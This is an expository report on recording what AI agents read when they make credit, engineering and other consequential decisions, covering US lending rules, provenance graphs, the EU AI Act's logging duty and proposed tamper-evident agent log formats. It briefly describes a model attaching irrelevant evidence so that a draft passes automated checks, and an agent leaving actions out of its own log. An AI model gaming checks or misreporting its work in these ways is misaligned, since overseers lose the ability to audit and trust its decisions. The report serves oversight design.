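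An applicant given the false reason would order the bureau file, find that the late payment is accurate and have nothing to dispute. If the bank had given an accurate reason, such as the expected closure of their workplace, they could have replied that they work for another company. If it had written only "employment", they might not have known what to correct, and would then have had to ask the bank in writing what information it had used.

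### What the lender must keep

According to the CFPB's manual for examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a lender must generally keep all written or recorded information connected with an application for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or 12 months for business credit. This wording is broad enough to cover the agent's log and a saved copy of the news page, if the bank made them. It is less clear whether the bank must save a page that the agent only read. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and specifically requires logging.

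### How examiners test the reasons

CFPB examiners review a sample of loan files along with the lender's policies, training materials and internal audits, and they interview loan officers. Their checklist covers whether the lender sent notices on time and whether each notice gives specific, principal reasons. A notice fails if it refers only to the lender's internal standards or to a score that was too low.

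The manual does not explicitly tell examiners to compare notices with loan files line by line, but an examiner could hardly judge whether a reason was the principal one without looking at the file. This comparison works well for finding reasons that the file does not support. It would not catch the mistake in the car loan, because the notice cites a late payment and the bureau file contains one. To catch that mistake, the examiner would also have to see the news page in the agent's log and ask what the agent would have decided without it.

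Examiners demanded more of some car lenders that used AI scoring models, some with more than a thousand variables. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that the lenders had not validated whether their methods for choosing reasons gave accurate results. Examiners told them to test those methods, and the lenders updated their policies and submitted reports on their validation work. For an agent, testing the method is more useful than checking whether each reason appears somewhere in the file, because a fact in the file can easily be true without having contributed to the denial.

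A lender is not liable for an inadvertent error in a notice, including an electronic error, if it corrects the error promptly and had procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. A bank might argue that an agent's false reason was such an error, but the argument would be weak if the bank had never tested the agent's reasons.

Wrong reasons can also help examiners find discrimination. FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024) says that findings from its technical review, which covers matters such as notices, may aid the separate fair-lending review. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but CFPB has since narrowed its own fair-lending work. In April 2026 it amended Regulation B to state that ECOA does not recognise liability for neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group (disparate impact).

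### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

CFPB issued two circulars that applied the duty to AI. *Circular 2022-03* explained that a lender cannot use its model's complexity to excuse a missing or inaccurate reason. A lender that uses a separate method to explain the model's decisions afterwards must be able to validate that method. *Circular 2023-03* dealt with the checklist of reasons on CFPB's sample forms. According to ICBA's summary, *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using AI* (2023), lenders could not simply pick from the checklist if the real reason was something else.

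Neither circular is in force, because CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, and its notice called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). CFPB is not supposed to enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them.

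The withdrawal of the circulars probably matters less than it appears to, because Regulation B and its commentary still require accurate reasons, and CFPB's examiners still check for principal reasons. But lenders have lost a plain statement of how the requirement applies to a model they cannot fully explain, and the remaining commentary describes decisions made by scorecards and people.

### The Earnest settlement in Massachusetts

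States can also act on inaccurate notices. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with Massachusetts (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The case concerned AI scoring models and human underwriters, not agents. Earnest denied the allegations and did not admit breaking the law.

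The settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes how the reasons allegedly went wrong. Employees who declined an application chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Versions of the menu left out some of the educational factors that the models used, and if the real reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee with no insight into the scoring model had to work out why it had declined the applicant.

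An agent that must choose from a fixed list of reasons could fail in the same way. If the bank's list had no entry for an employer's closure, the agent would have to report a different reason, even if it had correctly identified the news page as decisive.

The settlement requires much more detailed records than Regulation B does. Earnest must keep documentation of its algorithmic underwriting for four years after each decision. Its data for each application must include the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used the prediction, and the outcome. Earnest must also keep an inventory of its models with their parameters and the dates each was in use. Its procedures must make it possible to validate every reason on every notice.

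The settlement does not expressly require Earnest to record who supplied each input or how well it had been validated for lending. One disputed input shows why that matters. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for a college's average loan default rate. Although the source was official, the figure described a college's former students as a group, not the individual applicant. The attorney general alleged that using it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised, and Earnest agreed not to use it again.

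## Engineering decisions that rest on standards, supplier data and expert knowledge

Engineers relied on other people's knowledge long before AI agents existed, and they usually recorded its source. An engineer who does a calculation for a pipe joint typically cites the standard used, and a second engineer checks the work. The agent in the gasket example approved the part but produced nothing a second engineer could have checked.

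### What an engineering file already contains

A good calculation contains enough information for another engineer to repeat it. For the gasket, the file might hold the following.

| Entry | For the gasket | What an examiner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The joint standard's number, edition and clause | The source and its provider |
| Input data | The temperature limit, with the supplier's data sheet and its revision number | The source and its provider |
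| Calculation | The limit compared with the highest temperature in the pipe | How much each input mattered |
| Check | A second engineer's name, the date and what they checked | Part of the validation level |
| Approval | The responsible engineer's signature | Who answers for the decision |

In a written calculation, anyone can measure an input's influence by changing it. If the pipe reaches 160°C, the gasket passes with a limit of 200°C and fails with a limit of 150°C. An agent's decision has no formula to recalculate, so someone has to change the input and run the agent again. A plant's standard form would probably also have a line for chemical resistance, where an engineer would have had to enter the anonymous web page and the checker could have objected to it.

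US state laws also generally require a licensed professional engineer to sign and seal designs for the public, such as bridge plans, and the engineer may seal only work that they prepared or closely supervised. Many states exempt a manufacturer's work on its own plant, so the gasket might not need a seal. Like the clinician's signature in Medicare's pilot, a seal identifies who took responsibility but not what they read. An engineer who sealed an agent's design after reading only its summary would struggle to show close supervision.

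Aviation software has stricter records. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers trace requirements forwards to code and tests, and trace code and tests back to requirements. Tracing forwards reveals untested requirements, as the traceability matrix does in drug manufacturing, and tracing backwards reveals functions with no corresponding requirement. Tracing backwards would be more useful for the gasket, because it would lead from the claim that the material resists the solvent straight to the anonymous page. Developers can trace a software release before it enters service, but an agent gathers new sources for each decision, so the software around it would have to automatically record which source each claim came from.

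### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has not yet finalised its rules on AI. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) reports that an EU regulation that took effect in July amended both the AI Act and EASA's founding regulation.

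EASA's guidance for applicants barely covers language models. Its 2024 concept paper covers only machine learning and leaves large language models for later issues, and EASA warned that the paper was not definitive guidance. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next issue, which adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and systems that run with little or no human presence. The announcement does not mention language models.

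The clearest account of what the agency expects is a paper it gave to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. EASA (2026) calls for evidence that an AI system works safely within its declared operational domain, meaning the conditions it was designed for. This evidence includes requirements, test results, control of versions, performance monitoring, and checks on how the developer selected and labelled data. The paper suggests that authorities ask applicants:

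- what decision the system may influence, and what nobody should use it for;
- whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and how it connects to the safety assessment;
- how the operator will detect declining performance, misuse and unexpected behaviour;
- which documents, test evidence and audit access the authority needs, and what calls for an independent assessment.

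These questions are suggestions for early discussions, not a certification test. They cover validation well, and the one about unsuitable uses would have helped with the gasket, because nobody had checked whether the standard was suitable for use with the solvent. But they mostly concern the system as a whole, so an applicant could answer all of them without recording which document the system consulted for a particular decision.

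EASA's advice on tools is more directly useful for engineering agents. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it is fit for its task. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. An engineer could independently verify the agent's work by opening the standard and redoing the gasket calculation, but not by just reading the agent's summary and finding it reasonable. EASA also warns that simply placing a person in the loop is not enough.

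An agent that helps with certification would also need to record each source's legal standing. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) lists the documents that EASA issues, including certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance, guidelines and roadmaps. An acceptable means of compliance describes one way to meet a rule, while a roadmap only sets out plans, so a log entry that read "EASA document" would hide the difference. Companies are already building such tools. One of them, Xcert AI, was a finalist in a competition at the agency's September conference, but Ryan notes that attendees chose the winners by vote, so a medal would be weak evidence of the tool's accuracy.

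### PROV-AGENT and the 3D printer

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for software to record these links while an AI agent runs. It starts from the W3C provenance standard, which classifies pieces of data as entities, steps that use or produce data as activities, and those responsible as agents.

PROV-AGENT adds classes for AI, treating an AI agent as a type of W3C agent and each tool run or language model call as an activity. The record links each model call to its prompt, its response and the model used, including the model's name, provider and settings. If a tool relied on the model's response, another relation connects the tool run to the model call. Ordinary steps such as simulations go into the same graph, so a reader can follow data from a sensor through a prompt to a decision and the steps that came after it.

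Developers add one line of code above each tool and wrap the model in a small program that copies every prompt and response. The first version records about the agent only an identifier and a name, although the design allows more, such as the version of each tool.

Souza and colleagues based their demonstration on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The printer builds a part in layers, sometimes thousands. After each layer, sensor data go to a supercomputer at another facility in the laboratory, where a physics model predicts the results of several possible settings for the next layer and a separate step scores them. An agent then sends the scores and its earlier decisions to GPT-4o, which runs in the cloud, and picks a setting. Each choice influences the next, so a mistake on layer 2 can affect the rest of the part.

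The paper gives five questions that the graph can answer.

| Question | How the graph answers it |
|---|---|
| What led to this decision? | It goes back from the decision through the scores, the physics model and the previous decision to the sensor data and the original set-up |
| What were the options for layer 2, and why did the agent choose this one? | It retrieves the scores, the predictions and the model's response |
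| What prompt and response preceded a surprising decision? | It goes back to the model call for that layer |
| What did the decision affect afterwards? | It goes forward through each later decision to the last layer |
| Where did bad data start, and how far did they spread? | It goes back to find the cause, then forward to find the affected results |

Souza and colleagues ran these queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. Their evaluation, which they call preliminary, shows that the records connect across several computers. They did not measure how often investigators using the graph find the true cause of a fault, or how much recording slows the work.

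The graph answers the fourth question by tracing which activities used which data. This does not test influence, so the graph would return every layer after a bad decision, including layers for which the agent would have picked the same setting anyway. It is still a good way to narrow a search because, if the recording is complete, a decision can only have affected things the graph connects to it. The answer to the second question depends on the model's own account of its reasons, given in its response.

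PROV-AGENT would also need to be adapted for outside knowledge. It attributes any data that an agent's tool generates to the agent. That makes sense for a printing decision, but if a search tool returned a clause from the gasket standard, the record could name the plant's agent as the responsible party and omit the standards body. The W3C standard allows a developer to add the publisher as a second responsible party. The developer could also add who validated the clause and for what use, but PROV-AGENT has no predefined way to record this.

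Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, notes that PROV-AGENT is mainly for agents built on large general-purpose models, but engineering also uses learned models that have no prompts, such as a fast approximation of a physics simulation. Alnasir argues that explaining why a workflow took a particular path requires recording at least the model's version, its exact input, the rule or threshold applied and the path chosen. The threshold is easy to forget, but if an agent rejected a gasket because its estimated life was 4.9 years and the plant required five, the estimate alone would not explain the decision.

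### Knowledge Cards and the gearbox alert

A provenance graph can show that an agent read a maintenance manual, but not whether an expert would have applied the manual to that machine in that situation. In *Knowledge Cards*, Ferreira (2026) proposes that experts check the knowledge before any agent uses it. Each card covers one narrow concept, such as a particular way for a bearing to fail. Its terms come from a formal vocabulary, so "spalling" always means the same fault. Every claim links to its source, and the card states when its reasoning stops applying. A domain expert must approve the card before it counts as authoritative. When a new version replaces it, earlier decisions stay linked to the version that governed them.

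In Ferreira's main example, an agent at a wind farm receives a vibration alert from a turbine's gearbox and has to decide whether to send a maintenance crew, which is expensive, or keep monitoring. The card covers spalling, in which metal flakes off the outer ring of a bearing. It supports that diagnosis with a confidence of 0.89 if vibration exceeds 2.0 g at a frequency typical of the fault, the oil contains more than 15 parts per million of iron particles, and both readings are rising.

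The card is invalid if someone greased the bearing in the previous 48 hours, which makes the vibration reading unreliable, or if the turbine is running outside its rated range of wind speeds. In either case the agent must refer the alert to a person, however strong the signal. A similar card for the gasket could have listed the solvents an expert had checked the material against, and the agent would have had to stop when it did not find the plant's solvent on the list.

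The card can also express its reasoning in probabilities, so that conflicting signals shift a degree of belief. In one version, a rule that proves right with probability c receives this weight:

weight = log(c / (1 − c))

For the gearbox rule, 0.89 gives a weight of about 2.1. A condition that invalidates the card gets a weight large enough to override all the evidence for a fault, and Ferreira states that the probability of any positive conclusion is then zero. Software developers would have to treat that zero as "no conclusion", because a freshly greased bearing can still be failing. A program that read it as "no fault" would leave a damaged turbine running.

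The published example also shows why an expert's approval needs detail. The card gives the same diagnosis as plain text, as a pattern of signals and as a formal rule that a computer can check. The pattern requires more than 15 parts per million of iron particles, but the formal rule requires only a rising particle count. A turbine with strong, rising vibration and a particle count that has climbed from 8 to 12 would satisfy the rule but not the pattern. An examiner would need to know which form the agent applied and whether the expert had compared the forms. The example identifies the expert as an anonymous reliability engineer, presumably as a placeholder. A real card would need a name and, ideally, a date for the next review.

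Ferreira has built prototype cards for energy and drug manufacturing and released the format as a public draft. The paper reports no trial of an agent using a card and gives no data to support the figure of 0.89. Experts need time to write the cards, so they suit common, well-understood decisions better than a search for an unusual part. For the decisions they cover, cards provide a much fuller validation level than anything in PROV-AGENT. The two would work well together, with PROV-AGENT's graph recording which version of the card the agent read.

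### Argument graphs that link claims to evidence

Safety engineers often present the case for certifying a system as a structured argument. The top claim might be that a braking system is acceptably safe. Smaller claims support it, and each rests on evidence such as a test report. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes having a language model draft such arguments and conventional software decide whether to accept them into the official record.

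The software first retrieves documents that may bear on the case. The model then drafts a graph of claims, evidence, rules and assumptions, and the software accepts the graph only if it passes five checks:

1. Every claim links to at least one piece of evidence, or carries a label as an assumption that a person must approve.
2. All the evidence comes from approved types of source.
3. The graph includes every step that the rules require for that type of claim.
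4. No claims contradict each other without the graph showing the conflict.
5. Every part that the model wrote has a record of the model version, the prompt version, the documents retrieved and any human edits.

If a draft fails, the software reports why, and the model or a person revises it. These checks would have changed the gasket decision. An anonymous web page would not have been an approved type of source, so the agent would have had no evidence for the claim about the solvent and would have had to label it as an assumption. An engineer would then have seen the weakest part of the decision before the plant ordered the gasket.

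The first check confirms only that a claim is linked to evidence, so it can let unsupported claims into the record, although Moghaddam says they cannot enter. A model could link the claim about the solvent to the supplier's entry on temperature limits, and the graph would pass because the entry is real and comes from an approved source. Someone still has to read the evidence and decide whether it supports the claim. Moghaddam acknowledges elsewhere that linking a claim to evidence does not guarantee that the claim is correct.

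Repeated revision increases this concern, because a model that is repeatedly told "no evidence" may eventually attach something irrelevant. In the published algorithm, the software writes the provenance record only after a draft passes, although the design description also lists model calls and acceptance decisions among the events to record. A plant that adopted the idea should also keep the rejected drafts, because an auditor would want to see them.

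Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples and reasoning about its rules, but reports no experiment. We therefore do not know how often a language model would produce an acceptable graph, or how many false claims would pass all five checks.

### When a licence limits the snapshot

All these records are more useful if the plant keeps the text that the agent read, but it may not have the right to keep text from engineering standards. Standards bodies commonly sell their documents under copyright, and a licence may limit copying, sharing, or use with AI tools. For example, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft from Europe's standards bodies, includes requirements for record-keeping and logging. Its cover notice reserves "all rights of exploitation in any form and by any means" for the bodies' members. A company would need to check whether it was allowed to store the draft's logging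 clauses before keeping them as evidence of what its agent had read.

An agent can also copy parts of a standard without anyone planning it. PROV-AGENT's wrapper saves each prompt in full, so a prompt containing two pages of a standard puts those pages in the provenance database. After a few thousand decisions, the plant's logs could contain most of the standard, and the plant could then send them to an outside auditor. Moghaddam's design stores passages of evidence with permanent identifiers and access controls. The controls would help limit sharing, but the plant would still need permission to store the passages.

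A cryptographic fingerprint avoids storing the text. It suits standards better than supplier databases, because a standard has numbered editions and an examiner can often obtain the same one. However, sellers often stamp each downloaded file with the buyer's name, so the examiner's copy of the same edition would have a different fingerprint. Taking the fingerprint from the plain text of the clause would avoid most of this problem, if the plant also recorded how it extracted the text.

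The plant could also keep one licensed copy in its technical library, record the edition and clause in the audit trail, and let the examiner read the copy on site. Engineers already do something close to this, and it works while the licence lasts. But a plant that rents online access to standards may lose the old edition when it cancels the subscription or when the publisher replaces the text. The safest course is to negotiate, before the agent goes into use, the right to keep the passages it reads for as long as the decision record must be kept, and to show them to regulators.

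Even a lawful copy does not show whether the document was in force when the agent used it. Each page of EASA's 2024 concept paper carries a notice that copies are not controlled and that readers should confirm the revision status with the agency. CEN-CENELEC warns that its draft may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard. The audit trail therefore needs to record the document's status on the day of the decision as well as its text. For the gasket, the plant would record that the agent had used the current edition of the joint standard, and where it had confirmed this.

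## The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. It expressly requires only systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits to log which database they checked. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the logging duty to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

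A European version of the car-loan agent would count as high-risk because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness. It also lists pricing life and health insurance and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The gasket agent probably would not count, since chemical plants are not among the listed kinds of critical infrastructure, and neither would the agent that traded shares. An agent that only prepares material for a person's decision can sometimes fall outside the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people, as a credit agent does.

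The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. "Developer" is clearer here because "provider" could also mean the provider of a source. A bank that builds its own loan agent is both developer and deployer, and has the duties of both.

### Article 12, clause by clause

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a system be designed so that it is technically able to record events automatically for as long as it is in use. Other articles determine how long each entry must be kept. Because the recording must be automatic, a note that a loan officer writes after a complaint would not count.

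The second paragraph requires the logs to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the developer monitor the system once it is on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor it in use.

Suppose a European bank uses the agent that refused a car loan after reading a news page about the wrong employer. There is a good argument that the first purpose requires a record of that page, because the same mistake could lead the agent to refuse many people unfairly. The bank might also have added the web search itself, after the developer assessed the agent with credit files alone. That could be a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

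Article 12 specifies what the logs are for but not what they contain. It therefore leaves open whether refusal rates and error reports are enough to reveal such problems, as a developer could argue. All three purposes concern how the system behaves over time, and they do not include letting an outsider reconstruct one applicant's refusal.

### The exception for remote biometric identification

The third paragraph is much more specific. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as police software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The log must include at least:

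- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database that the system checked;
- the input that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so the log should normally identify both.

An examiner could learn a lot from these entries, but the paragraph does not expressly require the log to record the version of the database. A watchlist can change daily, so an examiner who knew only its name might find that the matching entry was no longer there. The paragraph also does not require a record of who added a face to the list or how well anyone had checked it. The system need not save the input from searches without a match. This protects the privacy of people who walked past, but makes it hard to check later whether the system missed someone.

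No other high-risk use carries a comparable duty. The paragraph refers to a single entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that entry excludes even other biometric systems, such as those that infer emotions. A few other articles impose related duties, but none requires a log of what the system read before a particular decision. Developers must address the origin of their training data, deployers must ensure that the input data they control is relevant, and people affected by many high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

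The paragraph is easy to misread as a general rule. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance page, lists the reference database among the minimum log contents for all high-risk systems. A bank that followed this advice would log more than Article 12 expressly requires.

### Six months for logs, ten years for documentation

The Act has separate retention periods for logs and for technical documentation, and people often confuse them.

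| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs under the developer's control | Developer | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months | 19 |
| Logs under the deployer's control | Deployer | The same | 26(6) |
| Technical documentation, quality-management records and the declaration that the system complies | Developer | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into use | 18 |

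The ten-year file describes the system, including its design, training data and tests. Like the model cards under HTI-1, it does not record what happened in a particular case. Eight years after the car-loan agent went on the market, an examiner could read how the developer had tested it, but the log of an early refusal might have been deleted.

The six-month minimum is short for many disputes, and well below the 25 months required for US consumer credit applications. Other laws in Europe can lengthen the period, or limit it if the logs contain personal data. Banks subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires, which may mean a longer period. For other deployers, the requirement that the period be "appropriate to the intended purpose" should often mean keeping logs for more than six months, but each firm has to work out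 how much longer.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on logging has a better test for irreversible harm. The developer must provide for keeping the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Under that test, the retention period for a structural part might be decades.

Firms have to keep only the logs under their control, so an agent's records may be split between companies. If the loan agent runs in its developer's cloud, the bank may hold only the final answers, and the developer would have to keep the rest. A search company's record of what it returned may be outside both firms' control.

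### Suppliers of tools and suppliers of knowledge

Article 25 requires a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the developer needs in order to comply with the Act. The article does not mention data or knowledge, so whether it covers the supplier of a source depends on how the source reaches the agent. The car loan example includes four ways this can happen.

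| Supplier | Is an agreement required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau whose feed the developer built into the agent | Probably | The feed is a service that the system uses |
| Company that runs the search tool | Yes, for the tool | It supplies the tool but did not write the pages that the tool finds |
| Supplier of bank transactions, if the bank connected the feed itself | Probably not, unless the bank counts as the developer | The article covers the developer's suppliers |
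| Local news site | No | It supplied nothing to the developer and does not know that the agent read its page |

Even the first case is debatable. The Act's preamble describes these suppliers as contributing to things like training, testing and software integration, which suggests that its drafters were thinking about how companies build AI systems, not what the systems read afterwards. But a live credit feed is a service in the ordinary sense of the word, and the agent could hardly work without it.

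An agreement with the bureau might not help the examiner much, because it has to cover only what the developer needs to comply. Since Article 12 does not expressly require a credit agent to log its sources, a developer could reasonably sign a contract that guarantees the feed's uptime and format but does not require the bureau to keep old versions or disclose how it checked an entry. The developer's duties on accuracy and risk management give it some reason to ask for more. The EU's AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, and a clause on keeping old versions and disclosing checks would fit well there.

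The article exempts third parties that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A free guideline on a medical society's website usually has no such licence, so the exemption would not clearly apply. The society probably does not need the exemption, because it is hard to describe as a supplier of components if it only publishes a guideline.

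### The new dates

Under the original Act, most duties for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The annotated copy of the law at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*, gives both new dates for the logging duty.

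The logging duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services, including credit. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and toys.

The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarified its scope. Broadly, the duties don't apply to these systems until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline. Agents change often, so this could cause disputes about which changes are significant. A bank that replaces the language model in its loan agent in 2028 may well have changed the design significantly, but it is less clear whether letting the agent search one more database would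 count.

### What the logging standards would add

The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a developer who follows it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

Two standards deal with logging. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out the technical content, and CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and links it to Article 12. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. Neither appears to have been published in final form by early December.

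The version of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025, reproduced in iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, requires developers to consider risk when they decide which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which to log. The draft also lists information that a log *can* include, including the "acquisition and utilization of stored or external data". That describes an agent's lookups well, but "can" in a standard expresses only a possibility, so a developer could leave out the news page and still follow this part of the draft.

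Under the draft, a log entry can also include a "source identifier", which identifies the component, person or system that generated the entry. For the car loan, this field might contain "search module" but not the name of the news site, which an examiner would need.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, shows that much of the draft concerns faults. The draft lists error codes, severity, retries and recovery steps among the information to log, and imposes no fixed format. These records suit a system that crashes, but the loan agent ran without any error and reached a wrong conclusion from a real page.

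The most useful requirement for an examiner may be that the developer must explain and justify, in writing, its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which to log. If the developer of a loan agent had chosen not to log web pages, the examiner could at least read the reason and challenge it.

Two definitions in CEN-CENELEC's draft could matter for outside knowledge. The draft defines input data to include data that a system acquires directly and bases its output on, which would cover a page that an agent fetched and used. It also defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur, so a log could record that an agent was supposed to open a certain rule and never did. Purolea's reply to FDA described this kind of omission.

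However, the draft defines traceability under Article 12 narrowly. The logs must let an authority or the developer verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The loan agent could pass that test, because its developer had designed it to search the web and weigh what it found.

The Commission does not appear to have published guidance on logging. It has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and on the Act's separate transparency duties, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

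### Whether a general duty is enough

There are good reasons to keep the law general. Article 12 covers exam marking, border control and lifts, and no single list of log fields would suit all of them. According to the ISO/IEC draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. A standard is also easier to revise than a regulation. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act, based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications.

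The main objection to the logging duty is that firms have to guess what to record. An engineering guide by aai-institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on this. The draft standards only partly fix the problem, because they leave the choice to the developer, subject to a risk assessment. CEN-CENELEC wrote its draft primarily for organisations that put systems on the market or into service, so a deployer, such as a bank that buys a loan agent, gets whatever logs the developer decided to build.

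The timetable adds to the uncertainty. The European versions are planned for publication on 30 May and 14 June 2027, about six months before the first deadline. The Commission must then review each standard before citing it, according to its *General FAQ*. Standards bodies can save time by skipping the final vote on a draft if the first round was positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they then leave comments from that round for the next version. A field on outside sources requested by a bank or consumer group might therefore not appear until after the duty had begun.

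Leaving the detail to standards also moves important choices out of public view. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent.

The objection is stronger than the defence when it comes to outside knowledge. The biometric paragraph shows that legislators could name a source in one line, without listing every field, when they thought it important. A similar line for credit, insurance and benefits could require the log to identify each outside source the system consulted, its version and its supplier. Until the law or a standard requires this, a bank can ask for it in the purchase contract, along with the developer's written reasons for what the agent logs and omits. Engineers have begun to draft agent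 log formats that cite Article 12, but adopting one would not create a presumption that the bank complies.

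## Proposed log formats for AI agents

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs but doesn't specify most of what the logs must contain. In 2026 engineers and researchers proposed several log formats for AI agents. The strongest protect the log well against later tampering. None has a dedicated field for how well a source had been validated or how much it influenced the decision.

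### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one log format for agents from all developers. It is an internet draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif hopes it will become a standard, but the IETF lists it as an individual submission, and no IETF group appears to have adopted it. Version 01 came out in August 2026 and expires in February 2027.

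The recorder writes one record for each event, such as a tool call, the tool's response or a decision. Every record must have twelve fields.

| Group | Mandatory fields |
|---|---|
| Place in the log | Record number, previous record's number, fingerprint of the previous record, session number |
| Agent | Identifier, software version, trust level |
| Event | Time, type, details, outcome, and whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action |

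The outcome field can be success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated (a person or a more senior agent took over). It records only whether the action went through, so approving an unsuitable gasket would count as a success.

The trust level rates the agent's identity from L0 to L4. At L0 the agent has no cryptographic identity, at L2 an outside authority has vouched for it, and at L4 both parties verify each other and keep checking that their credentials are still valid. An L4 agent can still rely on an anonymous web page, but an examiner could easily mistake the trust level for a rating of the agent's information.

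Signatures are optional. If the recorder signs a record with a private key, anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. From L2 upwards, the draft recommends that a separate component write the records and sign them with its own key, because an agent that logs its own work could leave things out.

High-risk systems must also log the permission for certain actions, such as a payment, before carrying them out. This is meant to stop a firm from adding the permission afterwards. However, the recorder applies the "before" label itself, so the label doesn't prove that the permission came first. An optional time stamp from an outside authority would help, but it would prove only that the record existed by a certain time.

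The draft does less to identify sources. When a tool returns text, the log must record the tool's name and a fingerprint of the text, but Sharif prohibits storing the text itself in the log. The gasket log might therefore record a web page as "web search" and a 64-character fingerprint, which would help an examiner only if the plant had kept a copy of the page elsewhere.

The one exception is an optional field for sanctions screening, which records the company that did the screening and the version of the list it used. The same two entries would be useful to a firm for a technical standard or a credit file.

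The draft's table of AI Act requirements also needs checking. It matches Article 12's reference database requirement to the agent's identifier, version and model, none of which identifies a database. It also presents a rule for biometric systems as a general one. The table gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duty, although the EU had postponed that date about three weeks earlier.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

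The fingerprints come from SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a 64-character value called a hash. Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. A hash chain feeds each record's hash into the next:

h(i) = SHA-256(h(i−1) joined to record i)

Sharif's version has the same effect, but each record stores the hash of the whole previous record, including that record's link to the one before it.

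Suppose that after the leak, someone at the chemical plant edits the log of the gasket decision, changing the source from the anonymous web page to "maker's data sheet". The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Record | Event | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer asks about the part | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent opens the joint standard | 04ab | 04ab |
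| 3 | Agent opens the supplier database | e95d | e95d |
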